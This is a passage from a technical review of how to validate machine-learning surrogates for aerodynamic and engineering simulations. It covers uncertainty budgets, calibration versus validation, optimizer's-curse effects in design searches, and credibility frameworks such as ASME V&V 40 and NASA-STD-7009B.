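| Experimental | Repeated wind-tunnel measurements near 0 degrees | 0.0002 for drag, 0.004 for lift |
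| Surrogate | Largest prediction minus the mean at each angle | Nearly always below 10% of the mean |
| Input | Not estimated | — |

The surrogate's error against the measurements was below 20% for both lift and drag over most of the range. The main exceptions were lift predictions near 0 degrees, where the true lift is almost zero and even a small error is a large percentage of it. Predictions at a Reynolds number of 4 million were about as accurate as those at the three simulated Reynolds numbers.

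Most of the surrogate's error relative to the wind-tunnel measurements came from the simulations. When the researchers plotted the simulation's error and the surrogate's error against angle, the two curves nearly coincided. In cross-validation, the network's typical error in lift coefficient was about 0.0006, so a better network would hardly have improved the agreement with the measurements.

At most angles the comparison error was also larger than the validation uncertainty, which under V&V 20 suggests an error in the physical model. The researchers call the comparison error reasonable in general, but whether it is depends on the use. A 20% error in a drag coefficient of 0.01 is 20 counts, ten times the difference between the repeated measurements.

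### How far to trust the NACA 0012 result

The omission of input uncertainty matters most, because it makes the validation uncertainty too small and so overstates the evidence that the physical model is at fault. By thin-wing theory, the lift coefficient rises by roughly 0.11 per degree of angle of attack, so an error of 0.1 degrees in the wind tunnel's angle would change it by about 0.011, almost three times the experimental uncertainty in the table. The network could have provided this term with little extra computation, since the angle is one of its inputs.

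Other inputs would have needed new simulations. The researchers set the turbulence intensity of the incoming air to 5% and suggest that turbulence levels are among the inputs to determine more precisely. Sharpe and colleagues tested a similar setting on three AeroZoo bodies by making the incoming turbulence decay faster. The force changed by 1.2 to 2.0% on two of the bodies and by 27% on the third.

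The experimental term is also doubtful. Ladson's report gave no overall uncertainty, so Kirsch and colleagues used the scatter between two nearly identical measurements, which they thought was probably conservative. But repeating a measurement in the same tunnel can't reveal an error that affects both readings, such as interference from the tunnel walls.

The measurements also depended on how the wing was prepared. Ladson glued grit to it to make the air next to the surface turbulent, as it is in the simulations. The slides for the same study, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (Kirsch, Fathi and Rider, 2024), compare three grits. Two gave nearly the same lift and drag. The third, which wrapped around the front of the wing, differed significantly, and Ladson reported that it cut the maximum ratio of lift to drag by 20 to 30%. A single experimental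 value therefore may not show the effect of such a choice, which can be larger than the instruments' error.

The "maximum minus mean" rule for the surrogate doesn't correspond to 95% confidence either. If the predictions from different runs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the rule gives on average 0.85σ with three predictions and 1.35σ with seven. The 95% uncertainty of their average is 1.13σ with three and 0.74σ with seven, so the rule's estimate is too small at some angles and too large at others. Like any spread between training runs, it also leaves out errors that all 100 networks share.

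A better estimate uses the surrogate's errors on held-out simulations. *A Surrogate-Assisted Uncertainty-Aware Bayesian Validation Framework* (2021), a study of flow over and through porous material, takes the surrogate's error variance from its mean squared error on a test set. If the team has a simulation at the validation point, it can calculate S − R, the difference between the surrogate and the simulation, instead of estimating it.

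The researchers also chose the network's size, the number of training passes and the turbulence model by comparing accuracy. They chose the data split the same way, trying three and settling on 90% for training. Choosing settings this way makes the network's cross-validation error look somewhat too low, but that error would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion that the simulations are the main source of error.

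If the researchers used the wind-tunnel data to choose the turbulence model, they later tested the simulation against data that had helped to build it. The effect is probably small because they had only two models to choose from, and it would have made the agreement look better, so it can't explain the large errors they found.

### Which error dominates

The NACA 0012 network had an easy job, with one shape and two inputs. Sharpe and colleagues measured the same chain of errors for AeroZoo's far more varied flows. To find out how accurate the simulations were, they solved nine cases again with changes to the mesh: seven from the collection plus a flat plate and a sphere. All the figures are mean velocity differences as a percentage of the inlet speed:

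| Source | Velocity difference |
|---|---|
| Running the same simulation on another computer cluster | 0.007% |
| Averaging over the other half of the time window | 0.34% |
| Making the first layer of cells at the wall much thinner | 1.2% |
| Making the mesh 1.5 times finer in every direction | 1.4% |
| ISLA, the best surrogate, on familiar kinds of flow | 8.2% |
| ISLA on enclosures other than boxes, with none in training | 25.7% |
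| ISLA on boxes with two inlets, with none in training | 145% |
| Difference between the equations and real flow | Not measured |

The surrogate's error on familiar flows is about six times the change from refining the mesh by a factor of 1.5. With a second-order method, that refinement removes 56% of the mesh error, so the full mesh error is 1.8 times the change. With a first-order method, it is 3 times the change. For the force on the body, Sharpe and colleagues found that the full mesh error was 1.5 to 3.4 times the change in the five cases that converged steadily, which would put the surrogate's error at two to four times the mesh error.

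The nine cases were also relatively easy. Sharpe and colleagues drew the seven from simulations that needed at most 400 core-hours, and none came from the boxes with a second inlet, a side outlet or solid walls on all four sides. The mesh error may be larger in those flows, but it would have to be far larger to match a surrogate error of 145%. In the easiest enclosures, ISLA's error was 2.6 to 3.0%, only about twice the mesh effect.

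On DrivAerML, by contrast, Transolver's best pressure error of 3.9% was only 2.3 times the estimated averaging noise in the simulations. The 3.1% error extrapolated for unlimited training cars is about 1.8 times that noise. These pressure errors aren't directly comparable with AeroZoo's velocity errors.

For a new enclosure in AeroZoo, a wind-tunnel test would mostly confirm that the surrogate predicts the simulation poorly, which a few more simulations could show for less money. For a car like those in DrivAerML, the team would learn more from checking the simulations against a real car than from reducing the surrogate's error by another tenth.

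### Calibration data and validation data

A team that finds its surrogate disagrees with measurements will want to correct the surrogate. Kirsch and colleagues suggest doing so for the NACA 0012, since the bias is clear enough to subtract. But agreement with the same wind-tunnel data would not validate the corrected surrogate, because the correction would be based on those data.

Calibration means adjusting a model to fit measurements. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate the separation between calibration and validation with a surrogate for a glacier in Greenland. Modelers train the surrogate on simulations, then choose the friction under the ice so that the predicted surface speeds match observed ones. They validate it against a different measurement, the speed at which the line where the ice starts to float has moved over the last decade. They predict how much ice the glacier will lose by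 2100 only after this validation.

Suppose a team fits p adjustable constants to n measurements with random errors of standard deviation σ, and the model is linear in the constants and otherwise correct. The typical mismatch is then σ√(1 − p/n) with the calibration data and σ√(1 + p/n) with new measurements at the same conditions. With ten measurements, five constants and σ = 2%, the mismatch would be 1.4% with the calibration data and 2.4% with new data. With ten constants, the mismatch with the calibration data would be zero, whatever the quality of the model.

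If the equations leave out an effect, the gap can be much larger. Calibration adjusts the constants to compensate for the missing effect at the calibrated conditions, and those constants may be wrong everywhere else.

When a team calibrates a simulation by running its surrogate thousands of times, the resulting constants may also compensate for the surrogate's errors. The 2021 framework for porous material accounts for this by adding the surrogate's error variance to the other uncertainties during calibration. It also uses different points in the flow for calibration and validation, although its reference is a more detailed simulation, not an experiment.

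Kulkarni and colleagues held back some of their measurements for testing. They froze the trained GeoTransolver and added a small network, which learned to predict the measured pressures from GeoTransolver's internal description of the flow. The measurements came from pressure-sensitive paint, a coating that shows the air pressure over a whole surface, and covered 18 conditions (two speeds with nine angles each). The small network trained on 14 of these, and the four held back were the angles of 1.5 and 3 degrees at both speeds.

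On those four conditions, the corrected surrogate had an average error of 2.3 to 2.7% of the range of measured pressures and an R² between 0.92 and 0.97. Interpolating between the measurements at neighbouring angles gave a lower R², 0.76 to 0.87, so the surrogate contributed something the measurements alone did not.

However, this test is validation only for a narrow use. The withheld angles lie between angles in the calibration data, and the measurements are of one aircraft shape, while the simulations varied the wing's geometry. The test therefore does not show whether the correction would work on a different wing.

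The calibration and test measurements also came from the same paint, so any error common to all the paint readings would be in both. The researchers list bending of the wind-tunnel model under load and the tunnel conditions among the possible causes of the disagreement. A correction that has learned how the wind-tunnel model bends could worsen predictions for a full-size aircraft, whose wings will bend differently.

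The same division applies when developers train on measurements directly. Hu and colleagues tested every model on measured flows, whether it was trained on simulations, on measurements, or on simulations followed by measurements. They found that training on simulations first consistently improved accuracy on the real flows. If developers use part of the measured data to choose settings, that part is a tuning set, even though it came from real experiments, and only the separate test set can be used for validation.

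### Agreement by luck

The surrogate's error can cancel part of the simulation's, as it did for the invented car. This also happened on the NACA 0012, where the surrogate was closer to the wind-tunnel measurements than its training simulations were at some angles. The surrogate learned only from those simulations, so it was closer by chance. It deviated slightly from them in both directions, and some of those deviations were towards the measurements.

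A few measurements can't always reveal that a surrogate agrees with experiment only because its error cancels the simulation's. Suppose a simulation underpredicts drag by 4% everywhere, and the surrogate's error relative to the simulation is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2%. The surrogate will agree with the wind tunnel to within about 1% whenever it overpredicts the simulation by 3% to 5%, which happens at about 6% of conditions. A team that tested only one of those conditions would conclude that its surrogate was excellent. The chance of three such agreements in a row is about 1 in 4,500 if the errors are independent, but neighbouring conditions often have similar errors, so the three tests should be at widely separated conditions.

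The best protection is to report how closely both the surrogate and the reference simulation match the measurement at each validation point. If the surrogate matches much more closely than the simulation, the improvement is accidental. Without both comparisons, a developer who retrains the network may lose that improvement without changing anything that looks important.

Judging all the validation points together also helps. ASME (2026) lists an extension, VVUQ 20.1, that combines many comparisons into one measure and can allow for errors that several measurements share. According to MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, the simulations differ from the experiments by more than the validation uncertainties explain if the combined difference exceeds its reference value.

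### Where there are no measurements

Engineers often build a model because they can't test the real system, so V&V 20 has no measured value D to use. For a condition without measurements, MARIN suggests fitting a trend to the comparison errors at the validation points and using it to estimate the interval for the modelling error.

For example, suppose the drag comparison errors at 2, 4 and 6 degrees are −3, −4 and −5 counts, each with a validation uncertainty of 2 counts. A straight line through them gives −4 counts at 4 degrees, with a 95% interval of about ±2.3 counts. At 8 degrees it gives −6 counts, and the interval widens to ±6.1. This wider interval is still optimistic because it assumes that the three errors are independent, although a bias in the tunnel would shift them all. It also assumes that the line continues to 8 degrees. If the wing stalls at 7 degrees, the line gives no useful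 estimate at 8.

In *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi tried this kind of regression on a surrogate for the same airfoil over a wider range of speeds. They kept several points out of the training data to check the estimate of the validation error. Any team with enough measurements can test its regression this way before relying on it.

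The regression is more believable when the new condition lies among the validation points and the flow behaves the same way there. ASME's validation training material (2025) gives the example of a model of busy traffic, which modelers should validate with rush-hour data rather than data from a quiet Sunday morning. For a surrogate, the team has to make this comparison with both the training simulations and the measurements, because a new design can be well inside the training data but far from any experiment.

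HiLiftAeroML is a collection of simulations covering 180 flap and slat settings, but Ashton and colleagues compared the forces with wind-tunnel measurements for only one landing configuration, at three angles of attack. The agreement was reasonable, and adapting the mesh to each flow considerably improved the predicted drag and pitching moment. The simulated aircraft differed slightly from the wind-tunnel model because the researchers replaced details such as the slat brackets with simplified versions that could move with the slats. They caution that these checks do not establish uniform accuracy for every shape in the collection.

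An engineer who uses that surrogate for one of the other settings can still check the prediction in several ways. The held-out simulations show how closely the surrogate matches the solver, and mesh studies show how much the solver's answer depends on the grid. Running a few cases with another turbulence model, or with different incoming turbulence, shows how sensitive the answer is to the modelling choices. But two turbulence models can be wrong in the same direction, so the spread between them does not bound the error. Without a measurement near that setting, the engineer should describe the prediction as verified against simulation but not yet validated.

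## Accuracy when the surrogate is used to choose a design

Test sets usually contain designs that were not selected for their predicted performance. In a design search, an optimiser compares thousands of predictions and keeps the design with the best one. If the goal is low drag, that design may really be good, or the surrogate may have underestimated its drag. The error on the chosen design therefore tends to be larger than the average test error, and the prediction tends to be too optimistic.

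Suppose 1,000 car shapes all have the same drag, and the surrogate's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one drag count. The lowest prediction will on average be 3.2 counts below the true drag, even though the surrogate has no bias. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. For the same reason, when many equally good models are scored on the same test set, the best score tends to overstate that model's accuracy.

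Real designs differ, which makes the effect milder. If the true drag varies between shapes with a standard deviation of τ counts, the winner's predicted saving is too large by 3.24/√(1 + τ²) counts on average:

| Spread of true drag, τ | Winner's predicted saving over the average shape | Real saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 counts | 3.2 counts | 0 |
| 1 count | 4.6 counts | 2.3 counts |
| 5 counts | 16.5 counts | 15.9 counts |

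The problem is therefore worst late in a search, when the remaining candidates are almost equally good.

Uneven errors exaggerate the winner's performance further. If 100 of the 1,000 equally good shapes are unusual and the surrogate's errors on them are three times as large, the winner will almost always be one of those 100, and it will look about 7.5 counts better than it is.

Ma and Zhao (2026) prove a limit on this effect in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* If the errors average zero and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average overstatement when choosing among N designs is at most σ√(2 ln(N + 1)), even if the errors are correlated. For the first example, this limit is 3.7 counts. There is no such limit for a surrogate that is systematically too optimistic about unusual designs.

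### Putting designs in the right order

A surrogate can have an excellent R² and still lead to the worst possible choice. Ma and Zhao prove this with a construction like the following. Half of 1,000 designs save 10 counts of drag and the other half save nothing. A surrogate predicts every design exactly except for one that saves nothing, for which it predicts a saving of 11 counts. Its R² is 0.995, but the design with the largest predicted saving is the one that saves nothing. Conversely, a surrogate that predicts double the true saving for every design has an R² of −1, yet the design it predicts to be best is always one of the best.

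The choice of design depends on how the surrogate ranks the candidates. Ma and Zhao prove that the chosen design will be within ε of the best available, for every possible set of candidates, if and only if the surrogate never misorders two designs whose true values differ by more than ε.

An error that all designs share is therefore harmless in a search. Suppose two designs differ by d counts, and the surrogate's errors on them have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. If the errors are normal, the chance of ordering the two correctly is

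Φ( d / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) )

If the true drag of two designs differs by σ, the standard deviation of the surrogate's error, the surrogate ranks them correctly with a probability of 76% when its errors on the two are independent and 99% when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. These figures assume normally distributed errors with equal means. A surrogate with a large error in absolute drag can still compare two similar cars well if its errors on both are nearly the same.

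That condition does not always hold. *Benchmarking Convolutional Neural Network and Graph Neural Network based Surrogate Models* (2025) tested two surrogates on a real car dataset. Both predicted correctly about 77% of the time whether a change to a baseline car would raise or lower its drag. They captured the differences between baseline cars but struggled with variants of the same one, which is the comparison a designer refining a car needs. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* argues that reliable ranking matters more than a low mean error in drag prediction, and suggests that production teams typically want a rank correlation above 0.9. That threshold is an industry rule of thumb, not an experimental result. A rank correlation over a whole test set is also an average, so in the example of the 1,000 designs it would barely change if a worthless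 design moved to the top.

Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *Decision-Aware Evaluation of Physics-Informed Surrogates*, compared the accuracy of three types of neural network with their usefulness for choosing printed plastic lattices that absorb impacts. The networks predicted how the force on a lattice changes as it crushes, and the researchers counted how many of each network's ten top-ranked designs met the limits on force and crushing distance. For the plastic PLA, the most accurate network, with an error of 0.119, had two acceptable designs in its top ten, while one with an error of 0.462 had five. For nylon with carbon fibre, the most accurate network had two and a less accurate one had ten. But the lightest of those ten weighed 6.9 grams more than the lightest acceptable design available, which was in the more accurate network's top ten. For plain nylon, all ten designs from each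 network were acceptable.

Each network in these comparisons was trained once, and the reference was a simplified formula-based model. Accuracy also clearly helps in some searches. *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy* (2025) tested evolutionary algorithms with artificial surrogates whose accuracy was controlled. Greater accuracy always improved the result with one way of using the predictions. With another, the rank correlation between accuracy and performance ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 on problems with ten inputs.

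### Why random test cases miss the errors

Suppose a surrogate badly overrates 1% of all designs. A random test case has a 1% chance of being one of them. If the optimiser compares 100 random designs and an overrated design always ranks first, the chance of choosing one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Ma and Zhao show that this is the worst case, and a team that tests only random designs has to allow for it. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% of its choices will be bad, the team must show that the surrogate overrates no more than about 0.05% of all designs. That takes about 5,800 random test cases without a failure, compared with 59 if the team tests the chosen designs directly.

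Their audit does this by rehearsing the search:

1. Freeze the surrogate. Fix the number of candidates per search and the largest acceptable overestimate of performance.
2. Draw a new pool of candidates in the same way as the real search will.
3. Take the design with the best prediction.
4. Run the reference simulation on that design and record whether the surrogate overrated it by more than the limit.
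5. Repeat with new pools, and count the failures.

The share of failures directly estimates how often a chosen design will fall short in use. To also measure missed opportunities, the team simulates one new random design each round and records whether it outperforms the chosen one by more than a set margin. This version needs two simulations per round.

The audit can also give a lower bound on the performance of most later choices. After 120 rounds, the team can take the 12th-worst simulated value among the chosen designs and say with 95% confidence that at least 80% of later choices will do at least that well. These results apply only to the surrogate and search that the team audited, so retraining the surrogate requires a new audit.

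### How well the audit worked

Ma and Zhao tested the audit on three searches small enough for them to know the true value of every option. Two covered the settings of machine-learning models, with 1,152 and 576 options, and the third covered 15,625 designs of small image-recognition networks. The surrogate replaced training each model and measuring its accuracy.

They fitted 432 surrogates of six types, half of them to data that contained only the worse half of the options. For each surrogate they measured the regret, meaning how much worse the chosen option was than the best in a pool of 100. They then calculated how well several statistics tracked it:

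| Statistic | Rank correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Audit with a very large number of rounds | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Audit with 120 rounds | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| R², searches over model settings | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| R², search over image-recognition networks | 0.33 and 0.38 |

The audit statistic here is the one that compares each choice with a new random option. On the search where R² had a correlation of 0.33 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.54), the 120-round audit had a correlation of 0.80 (0.70 to 0.86). Ma and Zhao acknowledge that some advantage is expected, because the audit is a small-scale version of the task whose outcome it predicts. The low correlation for R² is more informative, because most developers report R².

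A surrogate's accuracy on random options can be a poor guide to its accuracy on the option it selects. Ma and Zhao fitted two of the surrogates, both linear models, by the same procedure. On random options, one overrated 24.7% by more than the limit and the other 25.2%. When each was used to choose from 1,000 options, one overrated its choice 0% of the time and the other 100%.

Conformal prediction had the same weakness. Ma and Zhao used 120 random evaluations to set a minimum performance that options should have fallen below 20% of the time. That rate held for random options, but up to 99% of the chosen options fell below the minimum. Performance fell below the minimum from the audit at most 15% of the time.

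All three tasks were searches for machine-learning models, so the correlations may not carry over to engineering design, where the inputs often vary continuously, the flow can change character abruptly, and some simulations fail. The audit may also take too much computing time. A wing simulation can take 30 core-hours, so 120 rounds with two simulations each would take about 7,200 core-hours. A team that wants one good wing can instead simulate the chosen wing in 30 core-hours. An audit makes sense when the surrogate will choose many designs that nobody will check.

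### Evidence from engineering design

The clearest engineering example is *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026), which studies a power module, an electronic component used in products such as electric vehicles. Its copper and ceramic layers warp and crack as it heats and cools. Yeh simulated 60 designs, each taking about three hours, then trained surrogates on 48 of them and tested the surrogates on the other 12. Optimisers searched for designs with low warpage, low stress in the ceramic and low strain in the solder, and Yeh re-ran the simulation on 13 of the designs they chose.

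The surrogate for warpage had a test R² of 0.99, and its predictions at the chosen designs were off by 0.5% on average. The surrogate for ceramic stress had a test R² of 0.31, and its predictions were off by 16%. At the two designs that the main optimisers chose for the lowest stress, the predictions were 26% too low. For one of these designs, the surrogate predicted about 9.6 MPa but the simulation gave 13.0 MPa, worse than the 10.6 MPa of a design already among the original 60.

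In this case the test score was a fair indication of the surrogate's errors, unlike the cross-validated R² of 0.81 for the same output. The location of the errors supports the argument about selection, because on average 82% of the best trade-offs found by Yeh's main optimiser had at least one layer thickness within 1% of its limit, where there were few training cases. However, the simulated stress changed by up to 16% on a finer mesh, so some of the disagreement may come from the simulation.

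*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in aerodynamics. It examined NeuralFoil, an airfoil surrogate with an average drag error of 0.37% to 2.0%, depending on the flow. After a search for the highest lift-to-drag ratio, the error in that ratio at the best design was about 9%, partly because dividing lift by drag amplifies errors. When the search covered several flight conditions at once, the error was at most 2.7%. In the paper's car searches, every optimiser produced shapes with very low predicted drag and an unrealistic drooping rear.

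In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), optimisation methods reshaped cars until a surrogate predicted 30% less drag. Simulations of 20 cars per method showed average reductions of 14% to 21%. The surrogate predicted only the pressure part of the drag, so friction accounts for some of the gap.

A surrogate can remain accurate for the designs an optimiser chooses. *CANTO* (2026) reports a search over simplified car bodies with six adjustable dimensions. The search stayed within the range of the training data. CFD confirmed drag reductions of 4 to 20% compared with the best existing designs of similar volume, and the surrogate's drag predictions were within 2.2% of the CFD values. With so few inputs, the training data can cover most of the space that an optimiser can reach.

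The simulation may also fail on a chosen design, leaving no value to compare with the prediction. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a surrogate trained only on converged simulations to search over wings described by 38 numbers. Of 6,629 requests for a CFD score, 4,009 returned none, mostly because meshing failed or the flow calculation did not finish. The surrogate often predicted excellent performance for these wings. Classifiers that the researchers trained to predict failures had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 on the original data but 0.41 to 0.75 on wings that optimisers had proposed. The failures depend on the meshing software and settings, so some of the wings that failed might perform well in reality.

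These studies support the view that searches often end where a surrogate is least reliable. They do not test whether an audit would have predicted which surrogates would fail, so Ma and Zhao's correlations still need to be confirmed on engineering simulations.

### Designs that the search never considers

A disappointing result is not always the surrogate's fault, because the best design may never have been a candidate. Good designs often lie where several limits meet, such as the greatest allowed height and the greatest allowed mass. Liu and Zhao calculated how rarely random candidates come close to such a corner. With every input scaled from 0 to 1 and a best design that touches k of the limits, the closest of N random candidates typically has a total distance from those limits of

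(k!/N)^(1/k)

For 5,000 candidates, this is 0.0002 with one limit, 0.11 with three and 0.47 with five. Ten times as many candidates would reduce the five-limit value by only 37%.

To separate this effect from surrogate error, Liu and Zhao ranked the candidates by their true values on a test function. With five limits, setting some inputs exactly to their limits in half the candidates reduced the gap to the best possible value by about two-thirds. This made results slightly worse when the best design was away from the limits.

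They then ran searches on two simulated devices, with 25 initial simulations and 50 more that a Gaussian process helped to choose. One method picked each new design from 5,000 random candidates. Another started from the best candidates and adjusted the inputs continuously. For a magnetic coil, the continuous search produced a 7% stronger field than the random one. For a heat spreader, the random search reached a thermal resistance of 12.69 K/W and the continuous search reached 11.91 K/W. Adding candidates at the input limits to the random pool lowered its result to 12.09 K/W.

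Continuous search therefore finds better designs by moving into the corners of the input space, where Yeh's stress surrogate was also least accurate. A team using this kind of search needs training simulations at the limits of its inputs. It also needs to test the surrogate on designs found by the same search, because random pools would rarely include the corner designs the optimiser will choose.

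### Simulating the chosen designs and retraining

The usual remedy is to run the reference simulation on several chosen designs, add the results to the training set, retrain the surrogate and search again. The team stops when the predictions for newly chosen designs agree with the simulation within a tolerance set in advance, or when its budget runs out. The team should report only simulated values for the final design.

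Yeh carried out two rounds of retraining, adding 13 designs and then 8. The table gives the error in ceramic stress at the designs that the two main optimisers chose:

| | 48 training designs | 61 training designs | 69 training designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best compromise designs | 13% and 17% too low | 1% too low and 3% too high | Not simulated |
| Lowest-stress designs | 26% too low | 10% too low | 10% too low |
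| Test R² | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The first round of retraining removed most of the error at the compromise designs. The second hardly changed the error at the lowest-stress designs, and no chosen design had a lower stress than the best design in the original data. The remaining 10% error is smaller than the effect of the mesh on some designs, so more retraining might not have helped.

New CFD results have to influence which designs the optimiser proposes next. In *WingBench*, simulating the 32 wings with the best predictions gave a valid score 26% of the time at medium lift, and using the CFD results to reorder a fixed list of wings gave 27%. When Yang and colleagues used each result to guide the generation of new wings, the figure rose to 77%, but the same method gave only 4% at low lift.

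Adding only the designs with the best predictions to the training data can also be inefficient. In Ma and Zhao's tests on artificial problems, this approach needed 1,800 training cases to reach a given level of assurance about the surrogate's choices, while evenly spread cases needed 600. Concentrating on the region that appears best leaves errors elsewhere, and one of those errors can make a poor design look best in the next search. Adding both designs with the best predictions and spread-out ones is a sensible compromise.

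Some teams restrict the search or have a conventional solver calculate the final answer. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) limits the search to shapes for which the surrogate's own confidence score is high. Without that limit, the optimiser finished at a shape with a score close to zero. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) uses the surrogate's predicted flow only as the solver's starting point.

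Retraining changes which data the team can still treat as held out:

| Data | Still held out? |
|---|---|
| Original random test cases | Yes, if nobody has used their scores to change the model or decide when to stop. They measure average accuracy, not accuracy at chosen designs. |
| Simulations of chosen designs, before retraining | Yes, for the version of the surrogate that chose them |
| The same simulations, after they join the training set | No |
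| Simulations of designs that the retrained surrogate chooses | Yes, for the retrained version |

Yeh never trained on the 12 test designs. Yeh also left four other designs, chosen by a corrected version of one optimiser, out of the first retraining. The average stress error on these four fell from 14.0% to 6.7% with that retraining, and Yeh added them to the training set in the next round.

A prediction cannot replace a simulation result in any of these sets. Ma and Zhao construct a search that treats its surrogate's predictions as measurements. Given two designs, the search reaches full confidence that the worse one is better without running any true evaluations.

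Taking test designs from earlier optimisation runs requires less computation. The study of solver starting points used airfoils from such runs, and *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (2026) used about 200,000 building designs that optimisers had visited. These sets cover the region that optimisers search, but a different model may have guided the earlier runs, so the sets can miss designs that only the new surrogate overrates.

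Running the reference simulation removes the surrogate's error from the final figure, but not the simulation's own error. A team that simulates 30 designs and keeps the best will tend to favour those that mesh error makes look better than they are, so it should simulate the chosen design again on a finer mesh. When Liu and Zhao reran their heat spreaders on a finer mesh, the average resistance of the designs from one continuous search rose by about 3%. The advantage over random candidates stayed at about 6%, but the differences between the continuous methods were too small to say which was best.

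## Credibility frameworks and how much evidence they ask for

Running every test described so far on every surrogate would often take more effort than the surrogate saves. Engineering frameworks for computational models therefore require more evidence the more a decision relies on the model and the more harm a wrong decision could do. Engineers call the combination of these two factors model risk. The main frameworks were written for conventional simulations, so teams have to adapt them for learned surrogates.

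### Model risk in ASME V&V 40

In 2018 ASME published *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*, known as V&V 40, for makers of medical devices. The subcommittee behind it considers it general enough for other disciplines. A team using it works through five steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. State the context of use.
3. Rate the model's influence on the decision, compared with the other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. Together these give the model risk.
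4. Set a goal for each credibility factor that matches the risk.
5. Gather the evidence and judge whether it is adequate for the context of use.

The credibility factors fall under verification, validation and applicability (how relevant the validation is to the intended use). Each factor has a scale of two to four grades. For example, a team earns grade b for discretization error by showing that its results converge as the mesh gets finer, without estimating the remaining error.

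In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) simulated the bending of plates that surgeons screw to broken ribs, and considered two uses of the model. In the first, the simulation would be the only evidence that adding screw holes does not weaken a plate. In the second, it would supplement bench tests of plates with new curves. They rated the consequence of a wrong decision as medium for both uses, because a failed plate could mean another operation. The model's influence was high in the first use and medium in the second, so the first had the higher model risk. They applied the stricter goals to both uses, except that they relaxed the limit on error to 10% for the second.

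Park and Lee's example also shows how much V&V 40 leaves to judgement. They aimed for one of the top two grades on each of the 23 factors but fell short on three, mainly because they tested the plates under only one bending condition. They also predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%, but did not bend any of the modified plates to check. ASME describes V&V 40 as neither a step-by-step guide nor a quantitative method, so a reviewer has to decide whether such gaps matter.

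### Maturity levels at Sandia and NASA

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, uses a scale of maturity. William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano published its Predictive Capability Maturity Model in 2007. It has six elements:

- how faithfully the model represents the geometry
- how faithfully it represents the physics and materials
- code verification
- solution verification
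- validation
- uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis

Assessors give each element a level from 0 to 3, and the level a project needs depends on the use:

| Level | Typical use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early scoping studies | Little or none beyond judgement and experience |
| 1 | Support for design | Some, gathered informally |
| 2 | Support for showing that a product meets its requirements | Formal, with some independent review |
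| 3 | Approval that rests on the simulation | Essentially complete, with independent review |

NASA developed its own standard in response to a review that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current revision is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), or NASA-STD-7009B, and NASA (2026) offers guidance on applying it in a companion handbook. Engineers first place the model in a grid of influence against consequence:

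| Influence of the model | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: the only information | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: the main information | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: balanced with other evidence | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: limited support | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: minimal support | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

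Models in the red cells are clear candidates for the whole standard. For models in the yellow cells, project managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether to apply it. There is no pressing need to apply it to models in the green cells.

In NASA's framework, assessors score 11 factors from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. Five concern the model itself: the origin and quality of its data, verification, validation, technical review, and how well the team managed the development. Six concern a particular set of results: whether the use suits the model, the origin of the inputs, uncertainty, sensitivity to changes in the inputs, technical review, and management of the work. A factor that meets only some of the conditions for level 3 scores 2. NASA advises against combining the scores, so a high score for project management can't make up for a low one for validation.

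NASA's 2024 standard lets a team validate a surrogate by comparing it with a more detailed simulation instead of with physical measurements of the real system. The surrogate can reach a given validation level only if the simulation also meets that level. This rule is sensible, but errors can still compound. If the limit is 10% at each step, the surrogate could overpredict the simulation by 10% and the simulation could overpredict the measurements by 10%, which would put the surrogate 21% above the measurements.

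### What carries over to a learned surrogate

The table combines the items from the three frameworks and adds others that matter only or mainly for learned models. The last column lists what a team with a surrogate would do.

| Item | Transfer | For a learned surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Question, quantity of interest, context of use | Unchanged | State them before training |
| Influence and consequence | Unchanged | Rate them as for a simulation |
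| Quality of the physical measurements | Unchanged | Report their uncertainty |
| Mistakes by users | Unchanged | Check inputs and units |
| Independent review, version control | Unchanged | Include the data and trained weights |
| Comparison with measurements | Nearly unchanged | Add the surrogate's error to the V&V 20 calculation |
| Software testing | Partly substituted | Test the data pipeline, and accept a range of results from repeated training |
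| Numerical code verification | Substitute | Recover a known function |
| Discretization error | Substitute | Use learning curves and held-out cases, and run grid studies on the reference simulations |
| Solver error | Substitute | Measure the spread between training runs |
| Form of the model | Substitute | Test conservation and symmetry, and compare with simpler models |
| Sensitivity analysis | Partly substituted | Run it on the surrogate, then check a few results with the simulation |
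| Uncertainty of predictions | Substitute | Calibrate the intervals and measure their coverage |
| Relevance of the evidence to the use | Substitute | Check how densely the training data cover the cases in use, as well as the input ranges |
| Training data | Mostly new | Check coverage, failed runs and numerical error |
| Split | New | Hold out cases that are new in the same way as future ones |
| Tuning record | New | Log every model tried and every use of the test set |
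| Choice of designs by an optimiser | Mostly new | Test the surrogate on designs that the search chooses |
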